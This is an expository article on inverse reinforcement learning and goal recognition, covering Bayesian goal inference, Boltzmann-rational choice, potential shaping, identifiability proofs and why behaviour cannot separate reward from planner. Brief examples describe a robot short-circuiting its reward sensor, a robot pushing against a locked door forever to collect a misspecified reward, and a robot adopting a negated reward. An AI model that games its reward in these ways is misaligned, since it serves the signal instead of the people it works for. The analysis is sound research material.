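# Inferring goals from behaviour: reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning and the use of fixed lists of candidate goals

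## Two ways to infer what an agent wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number according to how much the agent values it. In goal recognition, a narrower problem, the observer has a list of possible goals and infers which one the agent is pursuing, usually after seeing only part of what the agent does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. IRL comes from machine learning and goal recognition mostly from research on automated planning, but the two are not always distinguished. A Springer reference entry titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives "intent recognition" and "plan recognition" as synonyms for IRL.

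Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people use IRL for different purposes. An engineer may only want a robot to copy a skill, and if the copy works, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches what the demonstrator had in mind. A researcher who wants to know what a person prefers does need it to match. Goal recognition nearly always has this second, more demanding purpose. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, list assistance for disabled people, workplace safety and smart homes among its applications, all of which depend on identifying the person's aim correctly.

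### A walker on a grid

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery or a workplace. In the simplified version used here, a walker starts at (0,0) on a grid, where the first number counts squares east and the second counts squares north. The shop is at (2,2) and the office is at (2,−2). Each step costs 1, and the walk ends at the destination.

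IRL researchers usually write such a situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Its parts are these:

- A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the walker it is the current square.
- An action is something the agent can do in a state: here, one step north, south, east or west.
- A transition is the passage from one state to the next through an action. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. On this grid chance plays no part, so a step east from (0,0) always ends at (1,0).
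- The reward function gives a number to each transition. (Some authors let it depend on the state alone.) A walker who wants to reach the shop receives −1 for every step until the shop.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward from every state. The walker heading to the shop needs no discounting because the walk ends, and the best total is −4. Six routes achieve it, one for each order of two steps east and two steps north.

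Two people who want the same thing may go about it differently, so a reward function doesn't determine a policy by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the connection between the two the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, bias and error. One possible planner always returns an optimal policy. Another, the greedy planner, considers only the reward of the very next step. On the walker's grid, it would have no reason to prefer any direction, because every first step has a reward of −1. The two planners therefore produce quite different behaviour from the same reward function. Skalse and Abate use the term "behavioural model" for much the same idea. In the automated planning literature, "planner" also means a program that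 computes plans.

### A reward function or a name from a list

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) uses Russell's 1998 statement of the inverse reinforcement learning problem. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. From these, the observer must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) shows that, in Markov decision processes, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

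Meneguzzi and Pereira define a goal recognition task as a model of the environment, an initial state, a set of goal hypotheses (the candidate goal set) and a sequence of observations. The candidate goal set is closed when the observer considers no goal outside it. They note that most tasks assume at least one of the hypotheses is correct, and newer work keeps this assumption. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the set contains a single correct goal, which the recogniser does not know. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026), which tracks robots, pedestrians and vehicles, assumes that the agent is heading to one of a finite set of destinations that the observer knows in advance.

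The two problems therefore have different kinds of answer. On a grid of 25 squares, inverse reinforcement learning gives a reward function of 25 numbers, one for each square. Goal recognition with the shop and the office on the list gives one name, or a probability for each name. The 25 numbers can also represent preferences such as liking the park or disliking mud, which the name of a goal leaves out. They are useful for predicting behaviour when circumstances change, because, as Ramachandran and Amir observe, anyone who knows the reward function can compute a new policy for a new environment. Knowing only that the walker's goal is the shop doesn't help predict where the walker will go if it closes.

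Every goal on a list can still be written as a reward function. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) do this directly in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*. For each candidate goal, they create a reward function that is positive on reaching the goal and zero everywhere else, then learn how an agent with that reward would act. Discounting makes earlier arrival more valuable. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.73 at the outset if it arrives on the walker's fourth step and 0.59 if it arrives on the sixth, so the shortest routes are again the best. A list of two destinations is therefore a list of two complete reward functions, each of which assumes that the agent cares only about reaching its destination, and reaching it soon. These assumptions settle nearly all of the 25 numbers before the observer sees the walker move.

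### Bayes' rule for goals

Both problems run a familiar process backwards. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe plan recognition as "planning in reverse". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the reversal a precise form:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

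The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its total over all candidate goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any behaviour. P(behaviour | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would behave as observed. The left-hand side is the posterior. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used this formula to model how people interpret one another's actions. In that model, every term is also conditional on the environment, because the same detour can suggest different goals in an open field and beside a wall.

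Suppose the walker always takes a shortest route and all shortest routes to a destination are equally likely. Three of the six routes to the shop begin with a step east and three with a step north. Three of the six routes to the office begin with a step east and three with a step south. A first step east therefore has probability 1/2 under either goal, so the posterior equals the prior. An observer who thought the office was four times as likely as the shop before the step still thinks so afterward. A first step north has probability 1/2 if the walker wants the shop and 0 if the walker wants the office, so it rules out the office.

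A second step east would not show which destination the walker wants either. The walker can reach (2,0), the halfway point, on a route that is optimal for both. Keren and colleagues named such opening stretches non-distinctive paths, and Anschel and Keren argue that a good recogniser must keep both goals as candidates while the stretch lasts. An observer who announces "shop" at (1,0) may be right, but has no grounds for being confident.

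The same rule applies to IRL, with a reward function in place of the goal. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior over reward functions and update it on each observed state-action pair to get a posterior. They assume that the agent's policy does not change over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. They also consider several priors. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some bound as equally likely. For planning problems, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the extremes, because they expect a few states, the goals, to have high rewards and most to have low ones. A closed candidate goal set amounts to a much more restrictive prior of this kind, which gives probability zero to every reward function except the handful on the list.

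### Where the planner enters

Both versions of the rule need a likelihood, and the likelihood always contains a planner. Ramírez and Geffner write the likelihood as a sum over plans. For each complete plan that would achieve the goal and that agrees with the observations, the observer adds the probability that an agent with this goal would choose that plan. The goal alone does not determine those probabilities. Abdelwahed and colleagues stress that an agent can reach one goal by several different optimal plans. The walker's six routes to the shop are an example, and "all shortest routes are equally likely" was an assumption about how the walker chooses among them. For IRL, Armstrong and Mindermann state formally that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined without a probability distribution over planners.

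Elhadad and colleagues built their grocery scene to show how much the inference depends on this. Their walker likes a park to the north, and so usually sets off north when going to the grocery. On the grid, suppose that a walker going to the grocery starts north nine times in ten, while one going to the office still starts east half of the time. A first step east now has probability 0.1 if the goal is the grocery and 0.5 if it is the office. With equal priors, the office's posterior probability is 0.83. The observer with the equal-routes assumption would have stayed at 0.5 after the same step, with the same list of candidate goals.

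### Boltzmann-rational choice

A planner that never errs makes the rule brittle, because one step off every shortest route gives all the candidates a likelihood of zero. The usual remedy is to let the agent make mistakes, and to make costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a with probability

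P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The parameter β is positive and sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. As β approaches zero the choice becomes random. As β grows the agent almost always takes a best action, and splits evenly between actions that tie. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting it: a high β fits direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

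For the walker heading for the shop from (0,0), Q is −4 for a step east or north and −6 for a step west or south, because a wrong step subtracts 1 and undoing it subtracts another 1. For the walker heading for the office, the values for north and south are swapped. With equal priors, a first step north gives the following probabilities.

| β | Probability of a step north if the goal is the shop | Probability of a step north if the goal is the office | Posterior probability of the shop after a step north |
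|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The step north no longer rules out the office. It favours the shop by a factor of exp(2β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 3, so the observer's confidence depends on β, which describes the walker's reliability rather than its aim. A step east is still uninformative at every value of β.

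Both fields use some version of this planner. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL algorithms assume the agent is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (maximal causal entropy). *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of the demonstrator. Ramírez and Geffner apply the same exponential form to the cost of whole plans, and *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) describes approximate rationality as a routine assumption of planning-based methods.

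The formula covers only one kind of imperfection. It gives actions with equal Q equal probability whatever the value of β, so no value of β can reproduce the habit of walking to the shop through the park. An IRL researcher could account for the habit by giving the park squares some reward. An observer who considers only the two candidate goals has to build the habit into the planner or misread the walk.

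Goal recognition also depends on the list of candidate goals. The posterior probabilities of the shop and the office add up to 1 after every step, even if the walker is heading somewhere else. Does the list make the goal knowable, or does it only stop the observer from considering other explanations?

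## Proofs that many rewards fit the same behaviour when the planner is known

Suppose an observer has no list of candidate reward functions but knows the environment, the discount factor and the planner, and has watched the agent long enough to know what it does in every state. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind determine it. No reward function is identifiable, and the proofs describe exactly which other reward functions fit the same behaviour.

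### The condition for an optimal policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an optimal agent. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state, so with d states the reward function is a column R of d numbers. The actions are labelled so that the agent takes a1 in every state. The matrix P_a1 has a row for each state, listing the probability of each next state after a1. P_a is the corresponding matrix for some other action a.

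Ng and Russell's condition follows in three steps.

1. Write V(s) for the discounted total that the agent collects from state s onward, and V for the column of these values. The value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a1V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, a sum of discounted visits to each state at every future step. It turns rewards for single states into totals over the agent's whole future.
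2. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it would pay. The agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does, so only the next state matters. Action a1 is at least as good as a in every state when P_a1V ≥ P_aV.
3. Putting the formula for V into that inequality gives, for every action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The first bracket describes how the choice of action changes the next state. The rest of the left-hand side is the value of each state.

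An example with two rooms, A and B, shows how weak this condition is. In either room the agent can stay or cross to the other, and the observer sees it cross from A to B and then stay in B. The value of B is R_B/(1 − γ), and the value of A is R_A + γR_B/(1 − γ). The difference between them is R_B − R_A, so the condition reduces to R_B ≥ R_A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do −5 and −4, or 0 and 1,000. However long the observer watches, the agent's behaviour rules out only the reward functions that give A a higher reward than B.

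R = 0 satisfies the condition in every environment, because the left-hand side is then 0. Every policy is equally good under this reward function, so the observed policy is optimal. The observer could require the observed policy to be the only optimal one, which rules out the zero reward function but still allows a reward of 0 for A and 0.001 for B. If R fits, any positive multiple of R also fits.

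### Choosing one reward from those that fit

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed what they described as natural heuristics for picking one reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard version, which favours rewards that make the observed policy beat its rivals by a wide margin. It scores each reward function R by adding up, across states, the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, then subtracting a penalty of λ times the absolute size of the rewards. It picks the highest-scoring R whose rewards all lie within fixed bounds.

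In the two rooms the gap is R_B − R_A in each room, leaving out a common factor of γ. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the score is

2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|)

For any λ below 2, the highest-scoring reward function assigns −1 to A and 1 to B. For any λ above 2, it assigns 0 to both. An agent with a faint preference for B, say 0 for A and 0.1 for B, behaves in exactly the same way, but the rule can return its reward function only at λ = 2, where it ties for the highest score. The bounds and the penalty therefore determine which of the fitting reward functions is chosen, without adding any information about the agent.

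According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell acknowledged that other preferences among the fitting reward functions are possible. One is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian prior. More recently, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the whole set of fitting reward functions and leave the selection for later.

### Potential shaping

The alternatives multiply when rewards can belong to transitions as well as to states. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ as follows:

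R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. It can make a reward function look entirely different without changing what an optimal agent does.

In a chain of three states, s0, s1 and s2, an agent can move one state forward or wait, and the process ends at s2. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering s2 and 0 otherwise. We then add a potential of 0 at s0, 5 at s1 and 0 at s2.

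| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in s0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from s0 to s1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait in s1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Move from s1 to s2 | 1 | −4 |

The return from s0 is the same in both cases, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 with the shaped ones, even though the rewards in the right-hand column make it look as if the agent wants to reach s1 and dislikes s2. The potential adds 4.5 when the agent enters s1 and subtracts 5 one step later. Discounted by one step, that 5 is worth 4.5, so the two changes cancel.

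The agent cannot keep the extra reward by waiting in s1. With the shaped rewards, waiting there forever earns −0.5 a step, for a discounted total of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, while moving on earns −4. Moving on is therefore better by 1, the same margin as with the original rewards, where moving on earns 1 and waiting earns 0.

The same cancellation happens in any environment. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so after discounting only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does and cannot affect its decisions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves a converse, that shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, that is sure to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is assumed about the environment. Within one known environment,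 more changes preserve them. Skalse and Abate show that one can choose a new value for every state and then set the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best. The other actions can be slightly worse or disastrous, because an optimal agent never takes them.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability means that different reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, differ only in their units, which is harmless. Experimental unidentifiability means that the environments tried so far do not separate two reward functions, although another environment would. Watching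 the same agent in other environments can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but it can never rule out the zero reward function, because an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

Their illustration is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but not enough to go out of its way. An observer then moves the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the agent now goes to y, the observer knows that it values y and can begin to compare that value with x's.

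Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can set any transition probabilities, and they give a procedure that resolves the reward ambiguity with surprisingly few environments.

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, whether to remain in one state or move to the other. Its choice shows which has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
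2. In every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a gamble that leads for good to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the gamble's average. Adjusting α after each answer halves the range in which the reward can lie, again for all states at once.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where ε is the permitted error when rewards run from 0 to 1. On a grid of 25 squares with a permitted error of 0.01, it takes five rounds to find the best square, five to find the worst, and seven halvings to estimate the rewards of the others, or about 17 environments in all. A grid with a thousand times as many squares would need only about twenty more.

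Amin and Singh concede that no real observer has this much control over the world. For an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments, they propose picking each one to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this greedy method comes close to the best achievable result with only a logarithmic factor more environments. They found it effective in simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. But the observer must still be able to test a willing agent in one maze after another, which someone watching a pedestrian on existing streets cannot do.

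### What mistakes reveal

An optimal agent's behaviour reveals very little about its reward because the agent never takes an inferior action. A Boltzmann-type agent sometimes does, and how often it makes each mistake indicates how strong its preferences are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses how much can be learned about the reward from such an agent's behaviour.

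Their agent follows maximal causal entropy, with a reward f(s, a) and a bonus for randomness weighted by λ. It chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

This has the same exponential form as Boltzmann-rational choice, with 1/λ in the place of β, except that Q and V now include future bonuses. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

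f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over next states. The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any V will do: for every assignment of values to the states, there is exactly one reward function that would give the agent those values and produce exactly the observed behaviour.

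Counting the free values makes this plausible. With 25 squares and four actions, f has 100 entries. The four probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy contains only 75 independent numbers. This leaves 25 free values, one for each square. The terms containing V are potential shaping with the sign reversed, so this is the same ambiguity as in the chain.

Setting V to 0 everywhere gives an odd but consistent explanation of the behaviour. The reward is then λ log π(a | s), and the agent has no reason to consider the future. A walker heading for the shop would prefer each step north or east for its own sake. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume an agent that is short-sighted in this way. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is, but not how much of the attraction comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to.

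### A second discount factor or a second environment

To tell the two reward functions apart, the observer needs to see behaviour under a different discount factor. In the chain, both agents move from s1 to s2 when the discount factor is 0.9, but they behave differently if it drops to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same. The agent with the original rewards still moves, because moving returns 1 and staying returns 0. The agent with the shaped rewards now stays in s1, because moving returns −4 and staying forever returns only −0.5/(1 − 0.5) = −1.

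Cao and colleagues generalise this. When two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities, the observer can write the equation for f once for each agent. Setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If the actions differ enough in where they lead, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

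Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that proviso into a test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ1T_a (first agent) and I − γ2T_a (second agent) side by side, then stack these pairs into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations, and it is one less than 2|S| because behaviour cannot reveal the constant. In practice the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank and make the test misleading.

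Some environments fail the test however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A walker who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it may take the same route every day, because neither can make the sun come out. If carrying an umbrella is an available action, behaviour can show how much the walker dislikes getting wet, but not how much they enjoy a fine day for its own sake.

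The same ambiguity can arise on a grid coloured like a chessboard, where a walker must step to a neighbouring square every turn, forever. Each step changes the colour, so a reward for black squares would add the same total to every route from a given starting square. An observer therefore can't tell from the walker's route whether it has that reward.

These theorems also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, in Cao and Rolland's work, or only on the state, in Amin and Singh's. If the reward may also depend on the next state, observing the agent in any number of new environments with the same discount factor cannot rule out potential shaping, because shaping changes the return of every path from a given starting state by the same amount. Observing the agent under a second discount factor can still reveal the shaping.

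### The econometric version

Econometricians met the same problem earlier in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who make a series of decisions with later consequences. John Rust's well-known application models the decision whether to replace a bus engine. In these models, the decision-maker's payoff is a reward plus a random influence that only the decision-maker sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the usual distribution for these influences, the model produces exactly the same behaviour as Cao's agent with its bonus for randomness. An observer therefore cannot tell whether variation in behaviour comes from hidden influences or is deliberate.

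Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the result that two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential. The standard remedy, for which Kang cites Rust (1994) along with Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, is known, usually zero. In the bus application, the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher supplies.

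The ratio of two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference between their Q-values, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Knowing the reward of one action in each state, the anchor, is exactly enough to determine that number. The probability of choosing the anchor then gives an equation for V with only one solution, and V gives all the other rewards. In the chain, setting the reward for waiting to 0 in every state rules out the shaped rewards, under which waiting in s1 has a reward of −0.5.

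Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because every pattern of behaviour remains possible. That is right for describing behaviour, but the anchor can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the agent's motives. If the agent's true reward for waiting in s1 is −0.5, the reward function inferred with the anchor is wrong, and no amount of further data from the same chain can reveal the error. In goal recognition, setting the reward to zero everywhere except at the destination is a similar assumption.

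### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and Abate give a general criterion for when reward ambiguity matters. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use of the inferred reward if all the functions in the same group lead to the same answer for that use. The table applies this criterion to data from a single environment.

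| Use of the inferred reward | Data from an optimal agent | Data from a Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy in the same environment | Enough, if the data show every optimal action | Enough |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Not enough, except in special cases | Enough |
| Find an optimal policy when transition probabilities change | No guarantee | No guarantee |
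| Find an optimal policy when the discount factor changes | No guarantee, unless actions never affect what happens next | No guarantee, with the same exception |

The proviso in the top row concerns ties. A walker who always goes east first on the way to the shop shows only one of the six shortest routes, so the observer can't tell whether the other five are just as good. In the second row, the optimal walker never takes a detour, so the observer can't tell whether going round by the park would be worse than going round by the station. The Boltzmann-rational walker sometimes takes each detour, and the one it takes less often is the worse one. These favourable entries depend on the agent having the planner that the observer assumes, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic for people.

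The remaining ambiguity is therefore mostly harmless for prediction in the same environment. If nothing changes, an observer who believes the walker enjoys every north-eastward step will predict tomorrow's walk to the shop as well as one who knows the walker is going there to shop.

Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that a change of policy alters the patterns of behaviour on which forecasters rely. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions. Past trades show only what investors do without the tax, so predicting how they will respond to it requires knowing what they want.

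The chain shows how a fitted reward function can fail when the environment changes. Suppose an engineer attaches the shaped rewards to actions, so that trying to move forward from s0 earns 4.5, and gives them to a robot. In the original chain, the robot goes to s2 as intended. If someone then locks the door between s0 and s1, the robot can earn 4.5 at every step by pushing against the door, so it will push forever. Under the original rewards, it would have no reason to push.

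Skalse and Abate prove that even small changes in the transition probabilities can cause large errors. Suppose an action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for arriving in s1 and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for arriving in s2 leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so behaviour stays the same. But if the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the same adjustment raises the expected reward by 20. The amount added and subtracted can be any size, so no shift is small enough to rule out a large error. Skalse and Abate measure how far two reward functions disagree about policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that every group contains pairs of functions whose distance in the new environment is 1 or as close to 1 as one likes. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, with the exception given in the table.

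These are worst cases, so they do not show that a typical fitted reward function transfers badly. The risk is smaller for an observer who has good reason to exclude rewards of a million, but that reason must come from something other than the behaviour.

Rolland and colleagues aim for less than full identification. They give a condition on two observed environments and a third, new one under which any reward function that fits both observed agents will produce an optimal policy in the new environment, even if it isn't the true reward. Working from only one observed environment requires stronger assumptions. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from an imitator's and attempts to split the classifier's score into a transferable reward and a potential. Kang shows that the expert's behaviour determines only the total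 score, which measures how good each action is relative to the others in the same state. The split is reliable if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the potential is again undetermined.

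## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate reward from planner

All these proofs assume that the observer knows the planner, which is rarely true when the observer is watching a person. Someone who takes the long way to the shop may enjoy the walk, be lost or be following a habit, and each explanation pairs a different reward function with a different planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much an observer can infer when both the reward function and the planner are unknown.

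They make everything else as easy as possible. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, including what the agent would do in states it never visits, so further watching can't add anything. Policies are deterministic and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π

Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy. Finding one is easy, but there are far too many of them.

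### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. They call the proof trivial. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could never produce the observed policy. In the two-room example, where the agent crosses from A to B and stays there, an observer who knew the agent was optimal could conclude that the reward for B is at least as high as the reward for A. Without that knowledge, a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B fits the behaviour equally well, because the agent's planner may always pick the worse room. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply conclusions about what ought to be.

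Observing the agent in new environments does not necessarily separate its reward from its planner. In the earlier maze example, an observer moves the walls and the agent goes to square y instead of square x. An optimal agent must value y, but a different agent might dislike y and plan badly, or go to the nearest marked square regardless of what it wants. The observer can treat any collection of mazes as one large environment whose state includes which maze the agent is in. The agent then has a single policy for all the mazes, and the theorem applies to that policy too.

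They do help an observer who can narrow down the planner in some other way. Suppose the agent must be either optimal or greedy. A greedy agent looks only at the reward of its next step, so it does the same thing in a given square even if the walls change elsewhere. If the observed agent's route through that square changes when they do, it isn't greedy.

### What the ambiguity can cost

Suppose a robot has to act on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward function. If the robot follows policy h, its regret is the best total reward available minus the total that h earns:

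Reg(h, R) = V*(R) − V_h(R)

The bound on this regret comes from a different problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), studied robots that receive their rewards through a faulty channel. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the cake reading is the false one. If every kind of fault is possible, the readings carry no information about the true reward. An unknown planner does to behaviour what the fault does to the readings, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry the bound over:

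max over R of Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ × max over h′ and R of Reg(h′, R)

Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour gives the robot at least half the maximum possible regret. The proof pairs each reward function with its negative.

1. Take the reward function R with the widest gap between the best total any policy can earn, M, and the worst, m. The worst regret possible is M − m.
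2. If the robot's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V.
3. Under −R every total changes sign. The best total is now −m and the robot earns −V, so its regret is V − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

Suppose the robot chooses which of the two rooms the agent occupies each day, with a discount factor of 0.9. One room gives the agent a reward of 1 a day and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If the robot always chooses B, the agent's total is 10 or −10, and the regret is 0 or 20. If it tosses a coin every morning, the expected total is 0 and the expected regret is 10 either way, half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret. Having watched the agent choose B a thousand times doesn't help the robot, because both reward functions fit that behaviour.

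This is a worst case, and a robot with good reason to think −R unlikely can expect to do much better. The bound was not new. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, thought that transferring the bound from the faulty sensor had taken little work, and advised the authors to put more weight on their other result, about simplicity.

### Occam's razor

Nobody seriously believes in a planner that returns the same policy for every reward function, but preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out such absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. The usual prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. Similar priors make learning possible despite many other theorems of this kind, but they fail here because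 some absurd explanations are very short.

The paper calls the pairs in the first three rows of the table degenerate. A minus sign before a planner means the planner reverses the sign of the reward before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R).

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Explanation of a walk to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The walker wants nothing and goes anyway |
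| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The walker likes each step for its own sake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | The walker hates each step and always takes the one it hates most |
| (−p, −R) | The true planner with the sign reversed | The negative of the true reward | The walker wants to avoid the shop and is systematically wrong about how |

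All four produce exactly the observed walk. They are short because a program for any compatible pair already contains most of the code needed for each of them.

1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R), and call its length K.
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The program now outputs π.
3. Add an instruction that turns π into a planner that ignores its input, with a zero reward function beside it. The program now outputs (p_π, 0).

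The new program is a few short instructions longer than K. No compatible pair has a program shorter than K, so the indifferent pair is within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair. For the greedy pair, the last step instead defines a reward of 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and adds a planner that loops over the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs.

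The fourth pair, which negates both the true planner and the true reward function, is the most troubling. The two minus signs cancel, giving −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Negating both again restores the original pair, so the shortest descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by at most a few bits. A robot that adopted the negated reward function would work as hard as it could against the person it was meant to help.

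Other definitions of simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones seems to count against the greedy pair, because its planner has to run π once for every available action, but the indifferent pair takes no longer than π itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent explanation in one and the greedy explanation in the other.

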